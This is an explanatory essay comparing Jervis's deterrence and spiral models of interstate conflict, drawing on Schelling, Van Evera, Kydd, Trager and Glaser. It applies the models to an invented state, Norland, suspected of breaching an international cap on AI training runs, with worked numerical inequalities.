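# Deterrence or Spiral: How States Respond to Threats That Enforce Limits on AI

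## What do the deterrence and spiral models say?

The deterrence model and the spiral model are two explanations of how states come into conflict when at least one of them would rather avoid it. In the deterrence model, conflict starts when an ambitious state sees weakness, so firm threats restrain it. In the spiral model, threats themselves lead to conflict, because a frightened state takes them as hostility and arms itself. The political scientist Robert Jervis compared the two models in chapter 3 of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Researchers still use both, and Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) treat them as separate classic models in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*. The models have opposite implications for whether to make threats, which matters to any group of states trying to enforce an agreement, including one that limits the development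 of artificial intelligence (AI).

In an invented case, twenty states agree to cap training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. The agreement and the states and inspectors that enforce it make up an AI regime. One member, Norland, then buys far more chips than its declared projects need and starts connecting them at a single site. Its government tells the inspectors that the site will run existing models for hospitals and ministries. The other members suspect but cannot confirm that Norland is preparing a training run several times larger than the cap allows. They warn that if the run starts, they will cut off Norland's supply of chips and freeze its foreign assets, and two of them hint at sabotage. A warning of such a penalty, stated or implied, is an enforcement threat.

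Norland's leaders might decide that the plan isn't worth the consequences and drop it. Or they might decide that the other members want to keep Norland weak, and respond by moving the chips into a tunnel and starting the run early.

### The two models step by step

In Jervis's deterrence model, an aggressor believes that the status quo powers, the states content with things as they are, lack strength or resolve. Because the aggressor mistakes moderation for weakness, these powers must often do more than the immediate dispute seems to justify. In his spiral model, no state can be certain what another state's weapons are for, so each assumes the worst and arms. Each sees aggression in the other's purchases but nothing alarming in its own. In a line quoted in Domsalla's reading notes on his book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, Jervis writes that believers in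 deterrence worry that aggressors will "underestimate the resolve of the defenders", while spiral theorists think each side will "overestimate the hostility of the other".

Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later restated both models in a class handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*. (Van Evera added the word "model" to Jervis's term "deterrence".) He described each as a sequence of moves that includes a mistake.

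A spiral starts when one state punishes another in the mistaken belief that punishment will bring compliance. The target instead becomes angry or afraid, and either widens its aims or becomes more willing to use force for its existing ones. The first state, still holding that belief, concludes that its punishment was too mild and punishes harder. Two states with only minor differences can end up at war this way. Van Evera recommends conciliation because he considers rewards safer than punishment.

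In the deterrence model, one state appeases another and expects the concession to satisfy it. The other state believes that its own pressure won the concession, so it applies more pressure and asks for more. At some point the appeaser changes course and issues a serious warning, but the other state has seen it yield before and dismisses the warning. It goes too far and a war begins. Van Evera counts two misperceptions here, the appeaser's belief that the concession would satisfy the other state and the appeased state's belief that the late warning was a bluff. He recommends being unyielding from the start. If this model fits Norland, the damage may date from an earlier year when the other members let a smaller breach pass.

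The usual examples of the two models come from the years before the two world wars, and Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024), an explainer for general readers, uses both. At Munich in 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, compromised over the Sudetenland, and Hitler concluded that Britain would not fight for its allies. Before 1914, Germany built up its navy to dissuade Britain from acting against it, and Britain responded by building more ships and forming closer ties with France.

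Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, called the two patterns the World War II model and the World War I model, but warned that they "only approximate" those wars. He thought war with Hitler would have come even if each side had read the other correctly, because both preferred fighting to the concessions that peace required. He also allowed that governments in 1914 may have judged one another's intentions fairly well. The two wars therefore help illustrate the models but are rather weak evidence for them.

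Van Evera's MIT OpenCourseWare handout offers three explanations for why governments keep punishing when punishment keeps failing. Leaders tend to think that circumstances forced them to act harshly, and they assume the other side knows this. Nations also teach themselves flattering histories, so they forget the injuries that others remember. And many governments believe that threatened states usually give in, when in his view such states more often resist. The first two habits lead a state to mistake hostility it has provoked for unprovoked malice, and to see it as a test of resolve that the other side will abandon if challenged. Members of an AI regime who regard the cap as a plain safety measure could easily make this mistake, because they would find it hard to imagine that Norland sees it as anything else.

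### The security dilemma

The spiral model builds on an older problem, the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself often make other states less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares states with householders. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars, but Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy of that size could also raid foreign coasts and cut off foreign trade. When Germany began building a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German fleet was an instrument against Britain, but wrote that the British overlooked how vulnerable German colonies and commerce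 already were to the Royal Navy.

A spiral can therefore occur without anyone making a mistake. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera distinguishes tragic spirals from those caused by blunders. In a tragic spiral, a state knows that its measures threaten others and will probably provoke them, but takes them anyway because it sees no other route to safety. Blunders come from false beliefs. Kaiser Wilhelm II thought threats would make other states compliant. The United States, advancing through Korea in 1950, did not grasp that China saw a vital interest in keeping American forces away from the Yalu River. Van Evera prefers to reserve the name "spiral model" for conflicts fueled by misperception.

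The distinction matters in the Norland case. If the other members misunderstand what frightens Norland, better information might lead them to a better policy. But if they understand its fears and threaten it anyway, because they are more afraid of an AI model trained above the cap, information alone would not solve the problem.

### The parts of a threat

Strategists treat threats as a form of coercion. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle 2020), an introduction for military practitioners, describes coercion as the use of future pain to shape another actor's choices, and stresses that the target decides the outcome. Brute force, by contrast, needs no decision from the target. The regime's members would be using brute force if they wrecked Norland's data centre, but coercion if they threatened to wreck it, because Norland would still have to choose whether to comply.

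A threat can work by punishment or by denial. Freezing Norland's assets would punish it for going ahead with a run, while a believable ability to sabotage the run would persuade its leaders that they had nothing to gain by starting it.

Deterrence, in the narrow sense, means a threat that aims to keep a state from starting something. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, for a threat that aims to make a state act, or stop or undo what it is already doing. A state that deters prepares its threat and waits, leaving the first move to the other side. A state that compels must usually begin the punishment itself and keep it up until the other side gives way, so it needs a deadline and a penalty that it can bear to go on inflicting. It must also explain how much it wants, because, as Schelling observed,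 "Go back" raises the question of how far, while "Stop where you are" is a simple demand.

While Norland's chips are idle, the members' warning is a deterrent. Once the run has begun, the same warning works much like compellence, because Norland must now visibly change course. A demand that Norland dismantle the site is fully compellence, and it raises Schelling's question because someone has to say how many chips Norland may keep. Outsiders may not learn of a run until it is well under way, so the members could believe they were deterring Norland when they were already trying to compel it.

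Whether a threat works depends on what the target expects. Jervis, in *Deterrence and Perception*, gives the basic condition: the expected punishment must outweigh the expected value of the forbidden act, and the expected punishment combines how much it would hurt with how likely it seems. Let *V* be what Norland's leaders expect to gain from the run, *C* the cost to them of the penalty, and *p* the probability, as they see it, that the penalty follows if they go ahead. They hold back if

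*p* × *C* > *V*.

Credibility is the *p* in this condition, or how likely the target thinks the others are to carry out the threat if it disobeys. Jervis admitted that scholars "know remarkably little" about how such beliefs form. They could not say, for example, whether a reputation for firmness belongs to a leader, a regime or a country. Credibility also depends on whether the target expects the others to persist. According to Jervis, Hitler expected Britain and France to go to war over Poland in September 1939, and doubted only that they would keep fighting once Poland had fallen. Norland's leaders might likewise believe that the sanctions will be imposed but expect them to lapse within a year.

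The condition leaves out assurance, the promise that a state that complies will not be punished anyway. Schelling thought assurance essential because a threat gives its target a choice only if obedience brings safety. He wrote that "One more step and I shoot" deters only when it carries the unspoken promise "And if you stop I won't." He added that assurances are harder to give in compellence, because a state that has retreated one mile has little proof that nobody will demand a second.

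Assurance fits into the same arithmetic. Let *q* be the probability, in the eyes of Norland's leaders, that the penalty falls on them even if they comply. They then hold back only if

(*p* − *q*) × *C* > *V*.

Suppose the run is worth 30 to them, the harm from the penalty would be 100, and they put *p* at 0.6. With perfect assurance (*q* = 0), the left side is 60 and the threat succeeds. If they come to believe there is a 40 per cent chance of sanctions or sabotage whatever they do (*q* = 0.4), the left side falls to 20 and the same threat fails. Once *q* is as high as *p*, a heavier penalty cannot help. The calculation also treats *V*, the value of the run, as fixed. A believer in the spiral model would object to this, because a state that expects an attack has more reason to want whatever might protect it.

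### Four possible targets

A footnote in Van Evera's handout sorts situations by whether threats improve or worsen the target's behaviour, and whether inducements improve or worsen it. This gives four combinations, each corresponding to a different version of Norland. The deterrence and spiral models are only two of the four, so evidence against one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

| | Inducements improve behaviour | Inducements worsen behaviour |
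|---|---|---|
| **Threats improve behaviour** | Norland wants the run only mildly, and either a penalty or a share in a joint project would end it. | Norland is ambitious and reads offers as weakness. This is the deterrence model. |
| **Threats worsen behaviour** | Norland is afraid, and reassurance would calm it. This is the spiral model. | Norland takes offers for weakness and threats for attack. Neither policy helps. |

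Where both policies work, the choice between them depends on which has fewer drawbacks. The choice matters most in the two cases that the models describe, where one policy succeeds and the other does harm. The remaining case, in which neither policy works, is easy to mistake for a spiral because tension rises after every threat. Jervis gave the example of the United States and Japan, whose conflict sharpened through the 1930s until the American oil embargo of 1941 and, four months later, the attack on Pearl Harbor. In his reading, the exchange of threats mostly revealed aims that had been incompatible from the start. Japan would risk defeat rather than give up dominance of China, and the United States would fight rather than allow it. So if Norland speeds up its work after a warning, the members cannot infer from that alone that the warning was the cause.

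Which of the four Norlands the members face depends heavily on what its leaders want. A greedy state, in Charles Glaser's term, wants gains beyond its own security. A security-seeking state wants only to be safe, and would accept limits if it believed that it would stay safe. Jervis held that the two schools disagreed mainly about the intentions of particular states, in his day chiefly the Soviet Union, and less about theory. Those who advised firmness towards Moscow and those who advised conciliation could agree on how threats affect each kind of state, but they disagreed about which kind the Soviet Union was. Other conditions matter too, including the target's strength and how it sees its own claims.

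Both models predict what a target will do, not whether the limit being enforced is a good one. A credible threat could make Norland obey the regime's cap even if the cap were far too low, or mainly protected the lead of the members that already own the strongest AI models. Threats could also wreck a well-chosen cap, so someone who supports the cap may still think it a mistake to threaten Norland. As Biddle points out, Schelling's analysis applies to blackmailers and hostage-takers as well as to governments. Van Evera does ask whether a state's claims are legitimate, but he asks in order to predict behaviour. A state that wins a concession on an illegitimate claim will infer a wider weakness than one that wins on a legitimate claim, and some states do not recognise that their claims are illegitimate.

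## How can the same threat restrain one state and provoke another?

A threat makes breaking a limit riskier for the target, and it also gives the target new evidence about the state that made the threat. The deterrence model deals mostly with the first effect and the spiral model mostly with the second. Any real threat has both effects, so a target's response depends on which is larger for that target, and a single inequality is enough to compare them.

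### One inequality for both models

In the basic condition for deterrence, a state holds back if *p* × *C* > *V*, where *V*, the value of the forbidden act, is a fixed number. Fear enters the calculation once *V* has two parts, one that depends on the state's ambitions and one that depends on how threatened it feels. The fuller version needs six quantities, and the letters for the two probabilities of punishment change:

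- *G* is what the state gains from the capability itself, such as wealth or influence over its neighbours.
- *S* is what the capability would be worth as protection if the threatener were hostile.
- *h* is the probability, in the eyes of the state's leaders, that the threatener is hostile, meaning that it wants to weaken or dominate the state whatever the state does about the limit.
- *q* is the chance of punishment if the state cheats (formerly *p*).
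- *a* is the chance of punishment if the state complies (formerly *q*).
- *C* is the cost of the punishment to the state.

A state that cheats can expect *G* + *hS* − *qC*. A state that complies gains nothing from the capability and still runs some risk of the penalty, so it can expect −*aC*. It breaks the limit when cheating looks better, which is when

*G* + *hS* > (*q* − *a*)*C*.

People who favor the deterrence model focus on the right-hand side and try to make the penalty heavier or more likely. Those who favor the spiral model worry about *h*, because a threat that makes the target more fearful also makes the forbidden capability more valuable to it.

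All six quantities are estimates by the target's leaders, and a threatener can misjudge any of them. Jervis recalls that during an internal conflict in Cuba, Theodore Roosevelt warned that raids on American property would force him to send in troops. Both Cuban factions thought American troops would help their own side, so both began raiding American property; in effect, *C* was negative. In the 1960s, by Jervis's account, American officials took great care to make their threats against North Vietnam credible; that is, they worked on *q*. But North Vietnam valued reunification so highly that it would rather fight the war the Americans threatened than give up.

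### One threat, two states

Norland, the invented state that had bought more chips than its declared projects needed, could be either of two states, A or B. The numbers below are also invented. State A wants the wealth and influence that an AI model trained above the cap would bring, and fears nobody (*G* = 50, *S* = 0). State B has less wealth and influence to gain (*G* = 20), but would value the model highly as protection against a hostile regime (*S* = 100). Both think a state that cheats has an even chance of being caught and punished (*q* = 0.5), and both trust the regime to leave compliant states alone (*a* = 0).

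At first the penalty is 80 for either state, so the right-hand side is 40. State A cheats because its left-hand side is 50, which is more than 40. State B thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the regime is hostile, so its left-hand side is 20 + 10 = 30, and it complies.

The regime responds to A's cheating by threatening every member with a harsher penalty of 120, which raises the right-hand side to 60. State A gives up its project. But State B takes the threat as evidence of the regime's real purpose. Its estimate of *h* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, which raises its left-hand side to 70, so it starts a training run.

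| | *G* + *hS* | (*q* − *a*)*C* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State A before the threat** | 50 | 40 | Cheats |
| **State A after the threat** | 50 | 60 | Complies |
| **State B before the threat** | 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 30 | 40 | Complies |
| **State B after the threat** | 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 70 | 60 | Cheats |

B's tipping point is the value of *h* at which the two sides are equal. With the heavier penalty, 20 + 100*h* = 60, so *h* = 0.4. B complies despite its fear when *h* is below 0.4 and cheats when *h* is above it.

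More generally, a threat that changes only *C* and *h* makes cheating less attractive only if

(*q* − *a*) × (rise in *C*) > *S* × (rise in *h*).

The threat raised the expected cost of cheating for B by 20 and the expected value of cheating by 40. For A, the right-hand side of this test is zero because *S* is zero, so no threat could have provoked it. An observer would conclude that stern threats work after watching only A, or that they backfire after watching only B. Someone who counted violators would find one before the threat and one after it, and might decide that threats make no difference.

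A still heavier penalty could restrain B. It would have to exceed 140 at *h* = 0.5, or 240 if B became certain that the regime was hostile. These thresholds assume that *q* stays at 0.5 and *a* at zero. But if the penalty would also hurt the states imposing it, the threat may become less believable as the penalty grows, which would lower *q*.

Fear can also weaken a threat in a way that greater credibility will not fix. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, the political scientist Frank Zagare calls a threat "capable" if it would hurt enough that the target prefers the status quo to acting and suffering the penalty. In his models, deterrence always fails without a capable threat, whereas a credible threat is neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence. When B's *h* is 0.1, a penalty of 120 outweighs the 30 that B expects from cheating. If *h* reached 1, B would expect 120 from cheating, and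 even a certain penalty would leave it no worse off than the status quo, so the threat would no longer be capable. Zagare faults earlier theorists for concentrating on the defender's threat and neglecting how satisfied the challenger is with the status quo. A frightened state is less satisfied with going without protection, and an enforcement threat can cause that fear.

### Why the threat needs a promise

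Suppose both states now see a 10 per cent chance of being punished even if they comply (*a* = 0.1). The penalty is still 120 and a state that cheats still has an even chance of suffering it, but the right-hand side falls from 60 to 0.4 × 120 = 48. State A, which had been complying, cheats again, since 50 is more than 48. It does so because it now gains less by complying, not because it has become greedier, more frightened or less convinced by the threat. B's tipping point also falls, from 0.4 to 0.28.

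These numbers illustrate Schelling's point about assurance in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, that the pain has to appear "contingent on" the victim's behaviour. He gives examples of the same need outside war. Rebels will not surrender without a believable amnesty, and libraries promise forgiveness when they campaign for the return of overdue books.

Schelling thought the need for assurance was clearest where each side fears a surprise attack. He wrote that an enemy who believes an attack is coming anyway has even more reason to take the forbidden step, and to take it quickly. This suggests that *a* and *h* are connected, because a state that thinks the regime is probably hostile is unlikely to trust it to spare those who comply. The example has treated them separately.

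Suppose that a hostile regime would punish a compliant state as readily as a cheat, while a non-hostile regime would never punish a compliant state. Then *a* = *hq*, and the right-hand side becomes *q*(1 − *h*)*C*. Before the threat, B still complies, because its 30 is less than 0.5 × 0.9 × 80 = 36. After the threat, its tipping point is only *h* = 0.25. At *h* = 0.5 the penalty would have to exceed 280 to restrain B, and the required penalty grows without limit as *h* approaches 1. Greater fear of a hostile regime now makes the capability more valuable to B and compliance less safe, so a harsher penalty no longer reliably restrains it.

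Threateners have some ways to lower *a*. Schelling observed that in a standing deterrent relationship, the assurance becomes more credible with each day that the target stays back and nobody shoots. A campaign of active pressure has no such record. It also disrupts the situation and gives the threatener both the opportunity and the temptation to change its aims partway through. The members of an AI regime might begin by demanding that Norland cancel one training run and then, once sanctions had begun to hurt Norland, decide that they also want the site dismantled. They may also face what the political scientist Reid Pauly calls the assurance dilemma, in which what makes a threat believable makes the accompanying promise harder to believe.

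### Why threatened states think the worst

So far the example has assumed that B's estimate of hostility jumps from 0.1 to 0.5. Members of the regime who want only a working cap may see no reason for it to change at all. In his psychological account, Jervis argued that leaders with peaceful intentions expect others to understand their motives, and so don't expect anyone to feel threatened by what they do in self-defence.

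One of his examples comes from Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense under Ronald Reagan. Perle argued that Americans should build up their arms if they were unsure of Soviet intentions, because they would need the weapons if the Soviet Union was aggressive and would only have wasted money if it was not. This assumes that the rise in *h* in the inequality is zero. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, made the same assumption as American troops advanced towards the Yalu River in 1950. He saw no danger of Chinese intervention because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them.

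When China intervened, American leaders still believed they had given it no cause for alarm, so they attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility. Jervis found the same pattern in India, which understood China's point of view in 1950 but saw the Chinese attack on India itself in 1962 as unprovoked. He suggested that when another state does something unwelcome, leaders usually decide that they misjudged its motives, when they may have misjudged its situation. Each side can therefore come to see the other as more hostile while remaining sure that its own conduct did not contribute to the other's behavior.

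The target has biases of its own. Jervis thought that states often read hostile motives into acts that a disinterested observer would call at least partly cooperative, and that they pay most attention to dramatic events, which tend to be threatening. American leaders drew few conclusions from the Soviet Union's withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War or its willingness to sign the Austrian State Treaty in 1955. Norland's leaders might likewise remember one announcement of sanctions better than ten years in which the regime left them alone.

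Jervis judged that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. He based this on historical examples, but acknowledged that scholars study conflicts more than peaceful relationships and that a state's intentions may remain unclear even after its records are open. He also named two exceptions, Britain's view of Germany in the 1930s and Israel's view of Egypt before the 1973 war. In both cases, the government thought its adversary was acting largely out of fear, and war followed. Attributing an adversary's actions to fear can therefore also be a mistake.

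The three types of spiral that Van Evera distinguished differ in what the threatener has got wrong, and each corresponds to a different part of the inequality:

- In a tragic spiral, the threatener has made no mistake, and knows that its measures will raise *h*.
- In one kind of blunder, the threatener has a false theory of how states react, so it misjudges what a deliberate threat does to *h*. One of Van Evera's examples is the Japanese wartime leader Tojo. His remedy is for governments to learn how often threatened states resist.
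- In the other kind, the threatener has a fact wrong. It does not know that the target has a vital interest at stake, so it overlooks *S* and does harm without intending to. Van Evera points to Kaiser Wilhelm II's failure to see that Britain would not let any single state dominate the European continent. Here the remedy is to study the other side's interests, and to stop teaching a sugar-coated history of one's own conduct towards it.

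Van Evera also mentions governments that bully another state because they think it is cowardly. He expects such spirals to be slower or not to occur, because the bully knows that it is bullying, and a firm response shows it that it misjudged the other side. Members of an AI regime who sincerely regard the cap as a safety measure would lack that correction. They could take an angry reaction from Norland as proof that it had something to hide.

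### Spirals without bias

The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) that even calm and well-informed governments can fall into spirals, without the psychological causes described above. He built a mathematical model of an arms race between states that reason correctly from what they know, and found that an arms build-up can still give the other side good reason to be more afraid.

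Each state in the model is either greedy or security-seeking. Each receives unreliable intelligence about the other and, depending on that intelligence, begins either trusting or fearful. A state therefore doesn't know what its rival wants or what its rival believes about it. In the first of two rounds, each state decides whether to build arms. Striking first brings an advantage, and without that advantage two security-seeking states would have no reason to fight.

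In the version that produces spirals, a security seeker builds weapons only if it begins fearful. A state that sees its rival building therefore knows that the rival is not both peaceful and trusting. The rival may still be peaceful but frightened, though it is more likely than before to be greedy. If the state were sure that the rival was frightened, it could discount the weapons as a product of fear. Because it can't be sure, its own fear grows.

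Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the arithmetic for this kind of inference. In their model, a hostile state always acts aggressively, while a peaceful act has some chance π of looking aggressive. A state that starts with a probability *h* that its rival is hostile, and then sees what looks like an aggressive act, should raise that probability to

*h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)π).

The formula also applies to State B if π is the chance that a regime with no hostile aims would issue a threat like the one B received, and if a hostile regime would certainly have issued it. B starts at *h* = 0.1. If a well-meaning regime would make such a threat one time in nine, B should raise *h* to 0.5, as in the example. If a well-meaning regime would do so more than one time in six, *h* stays below B's tipping point of 0.4. If it would always do so, B learns nothing about the regime's motives and *h* stays at 0.1.

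So the size of the jump depends on how rarely a state that meant no harm would make such a threat. A penalty that a treaty lays down in advance for every member is weaker evidence of malice than one that a few members devise for Norland alone. The kind of pressure may matter too. In June 1945, French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against their allies' wishes, and had announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it withdrew, and the threat worked. Schelling called this pressure "nonhostile" because it was not quite the sort of thing that provokes a military response. France was also an ally that depended on those supplies, so it presumably started with a low estimate of American hostility.

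Acemoglu and Wolitzky also work out how much fear a peaceful relationship can survive. Two players each choose to be dovish or hawkish. A normal player gets 1 if both are dovish and 0 if both are hawkish. It gets *g*, which is less than 1, for being hawkish towards a dove, and loses *l* for being dovish towards a hawk. A "bad" player is always hawkish. If both choose at the same time, peace is possible only while each player's estimate that the other is bad is no higher than

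(1 − *g*) / (1 − *g* + *l*).

If *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, the limit is one third. If being caught unprepared were four times as bad (*l* = 4), the limit would be one ninth. State B's tipping point behaves similarly. The more the capability is worth as protection, the less fear it takes to make B cheat.

In their model, trust has to be mutual, which *h* alone does not capture. Suppose everyone knows that the first player is normal, but the first player strongly suspects that the second is bad. The first will then be hawkish out of fear. The second can foresee this, so it will be hawkish too, even though it knows the first is normal. Norland could believe everything the regime said about its aims and still arm, because it expected the regime to act on its suspicion of Norland.

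According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, Kydd later concluded that such tragedies, in which two security seekers spiral into conflict, are probably a small share of observed conflicts, especially as information improves. They reply that this need not be true when the states interact repeatedly. If both sides can see when one of them has misread a peaceful act, two normal states eventually learn to trust each other. If the misreading is private, the state that acted peacefully sees a hostile response without knowing that its act was misread, and conflict can last a long time or become permanent. In their model this can happen with substantial probability even when misreadings are extremely rare. They suggest that misreadings are more likely where actions are hard to observe, as in covert and cyber operations, although they call this speculation. Sabotage of AI projects would be covert almost by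 definition, so an accident at Norland's data centre could look like an attack.

In Kydd's model, security seekers can also sometimes get out of a spiral by holding back from building to show that they mean no harm. He found that weak states, and states that would lose a lot from arms races and wars, are especially likely to do this. The restraint has to carry some risk, because a greedy state would copy a risk-free gesture, but if the risk is too great, a frightened state will not dare to hold back.

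### Why a harmless threat would carry no information

A regime may not always be able to find a threat that raises *q* without changing *h*. Robert Trager (2010) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a private threat can be believable precisely because it might turn the target into an enemy.

A state can believe a threat made only in words. This is puzzling, because a state that would never fight seems to have as much reason to make such a threat as one that would. Trager, a political scientist, begins with an example from 1876, when Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered, privately and very delicately, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. It had made no public commitment and moved no troops, yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary. Trager argues that both governments knew even a veiled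 threat might drive Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's bitter rival. Germany would have been unlikely to take that risk over something it did not care about.

His model has three stages. A "deterrer" first makes a threat or stays silent, and neither choice carries a penalty in itself. The target then decides whether to do what the deterrer objects to, and whether to prepare for conflict, for example by arming, mobilising or finding allies. Finally, each side decides whether to go to war. Earlier models mostly gave the target only two choices, to yield or stand firm. Adding the option to prepare changes the result. If preparations have no effect, every deterrer may as well threaten, and the target learns nothing that changes its behaviour. If they do, a threat can leave an irresolute deterrer worse off than silence would have, because it may face a prepared and hostile state, so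 only the more resolute deterrers will take that risk.

In Trager's worked example, the target initially thinks there is a 14 per cent chance that the deterrer would fight over the issue. Deterrers threaten 46 per cent of the time, and none of those that stay silent would fight, so a threat raises the target's estimate to 31 per cent. The same threat makes the target back down 66 per cent of the time and prepare for war and fight the other 34 per cent, depending on how damaging it would find a war. Without a threat, the target never backs down.

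Trager chose the numbers behind these figures for illustration, so they do not estimate how often real threats succeed, but they do show that the two effects can be inseparable. In his inequality, the target revises *q*, which the example of States A and B held fixed. If the sterner threat had also raised *q* from 0.5 to 0.6, the right-hand side for B would have been 72, just above its 70, and B would have complied despite its fear. A regime might get that result by showing how seriously it takes the cap. But on Trager's account, the threat is credible partly because it could turn B hostile, so the regime cannot gain the extra credibility without running that risk. It could seek credibility in other ways, such as building a reputation for keeping its word or taking measures that require it to give something up.

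The mechanism fails at both extremes. If targets nearly always give in, even states unwilling to fight will make threats, so threats no longer show resolve. If targets nearly always prepare and fight, states willing to fight do better to hide their intentions and catch the target unprepared. Trager calls the resulting wars "diplomatically avoidable" because some of those targets would have backed down if warned. States that could sabotage Norland's data centre only while it was poorly guarded would have the same reason to give no warning.

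A credible threat can therefore still fail. When John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev met in June 1961, each threatened war if the other would not accept his terms over Berlin. Afterwards Khrushchev approved most of a plan by the KGB, the Soviet security service, to tie down American resources by stirring up trouble around the world. Kennedy told his military chiefs that the United States might want to be the first to escalate to general nuclear war. In Trager's reading, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 because it found American threats credible. He also suggests that China's decision in the 1950s to pursue nuclear weapons may have been partly a response to American threats over Taiwan. The worst outcome for an AI regime would be similar, with the threat giving its target a reason to build the dangerous capability.

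Trager assumes in his model that the deterrer prefers peace if the target complies, and he treats each threat as including a promise not to attack in that case. This amounts to setting *a* at zero. The assumption may be more favorable to threateners than real conditions are, because a target that doubted the promise would have more reason to prepare and less to gain by backing down.

### What the inequality leaves out

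The inequality describes a single decision, but a dispute usually involves several. In one of Zagare's games, a challenger decides whether to make a demand, a defender decides whether to resist, and the challenger then backs down or fights. Deterrence can succeed even when neither side is willing to fight, because the challenger foresees that the defender will resist and that the challenger will then have to back down in humiliation. If only the challenger is willing to fight, the defender gives in and deterrence fails. Norland's response to being caught by the regime could therefore matter as much as the severity of the penalty.

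The inequality also treats a state as one mind weighing gains against losses. Jervis listed reasons why a government might choose a war it expected to lose, including honour, domestic politics and the wish to impress other countries. Leaders may believe that even a short, unsuccessful war would unite the public behind them. They may also find it more dangerous at home to give something up than to fail to gain it, since people feel losses more keenly than gains. These motives are neither greed nor fear of the threatener, so they fit neither *G* nor *hS*. Anger also fits neither term, because an angry government may defy a threat for the satisfaction of doing so, even if it expects to be no richer or safer afterwards. Researchers have looked for anger as a reaction to threats in laboratory experiments.

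A threat can also make it harder for a state to give way. Jervis quotes a 1953 American intelligence paper on how to press China and the Soviet Union into an armistice in Korea. Its analysts thought the two governments would probably agree if they faced a clear choice between concessions and severe military damage before any new attacks began. But that choice would be hard to present in advance, and once the attacks had started, Communist "power and prestige" would be more deeply involved, making concessions harder. Sanctions on Norland could have a similar effect. Its leaders might be willing to cancel a training run that few people have heard of, but find it much harder to cancel one that has become a public test of whether foreigners can give their country orders.

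## Which states and situations fit each model?

In the example of States A and B, the ambitious state feared nobody and the frightened state had modest ambitions. Real states can combine ambition and fear in other ways. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Glaser (1992) therefore treated greed and insecurity as separate features of a state. He argued that Jervis's two models overlook some types of adversary, most importantly the state that is both greedy and insecure.

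### Greed and insecurity

Glaser calls the opposite of a greedy state "not greedy". He avoids the usual label, "status quo power", because a state content with existing borders may still fight for land it thinks it needs to be safe, so its neighbours may have to deter it too.

Norland can be greedy or not, and insecure or not, which gives four versions of it. In the inequality *G* + *hS* > (*q* − *a*)*C*, *G* represents greed and *hS* represents insecurity.

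| | Secure | Insecure |
|---|---|---|
| **Not greedy** | Norland has little use for a run above the cap. It needs no threat, and a threat could frighten it. | Norland wants the run as protection, and a threat makes it want the run more. This is the spiral model. |
| **Greedy** | Norland wants wealth and influence and knows that the regime means no harm. A threat raises the cost and restrains it. This is the deterrence model. | Norland wants both influence and protection. A threat raises the cost of the run and its value at the same time. |

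In Glaser's account, the deterrence model assumes that the adversary is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender, knows that the defender is not greedy, reads concessions as weakness, and treats a retreat on one issue as evidence about all the others. Deterrence theory in general does not require these assumptions, although people often confuse it with the deterrence model. For an AI regime, the important assumption is that the target knows the defender is harmless. If *h* is zero and stays there, a threat adds to the penalty for cheating and changes nothing else.

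A state that is neither greedy nor insecure can become insecure because of a threat meant for someone else, much as State B did.

Besides seeking protection, Glaser notes, insecure states compromise less in political disputes and use more confrontational tactics in a crisis. They also have more reason to launch a preventive attack, striking now because they expect a rival to be stronger later. A frightened Norland might refuse an inspection that it would once have allowed, or sabotage the other members' data centres before their lead grew.

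A state that is both greedy and insecure is the hardest case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Norland has State A's ambition and State B's fear (*G* = 50, *S* = 100) and initially sees a 20 per cent chance that the regime is hostile. As before, a state has a 50 per cent chance of suffering the penalty if it cheats and no chance if it complies.

| Policy | Penalty | *h* | *G* + *hS* | (*q* − *a*)*C* | Result |
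|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 80 | 0.2 | 70 | 40 | Cheats |
| **Heavier penalty, which causes fear** | 120 | 0.5 | 100 | 60 | Cheats |
| **Complete reassurance** | 80 | 0 | 50 | 40 | Cheats |
| **Heavier penalty with reassurance** | 120 | 0.05 | 55 | 60 | Complies |

Neither policy works alone here, and combining them is hard because the heavier penalty itself creates fear. A regime that relied on severity alone would need a penalty above 200 if *h* stayed at 0.5. Glaser observes that a defender facing a greedy and insecure adversary may need the same policies as a defender who is unsure which model applies. In both situations, the defender has to restrain ambition without adding to fear.

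Greed and insecurity can also have the same cause. Glaser suggests that a state that is bad at evaluating its own policies may justify greedy acts as self-defence and come to believe the justification. It may also fail to see that its own greed provoked the alliance that now frightens it. Norland could begin its run to make a profit, suffer sanctions, and then sincerely describe the run as protection against the states that imposed them.

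Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the standard prescription for a greedy state is to deter it, but that for an insecure state "the solution is not so simple". His earlier article allows that a state trying to compel a target might deliberately make it more insecure, then offer to relieve that insecurity in return for compliance. For example, the regime could openly prepare to sabotage Norland's site and promise to stand down once Norland dismantled it. This would work only if Norland believed the promise, so it depends on assurance even more than an ordinary threat does.

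### Van Evera's conditions

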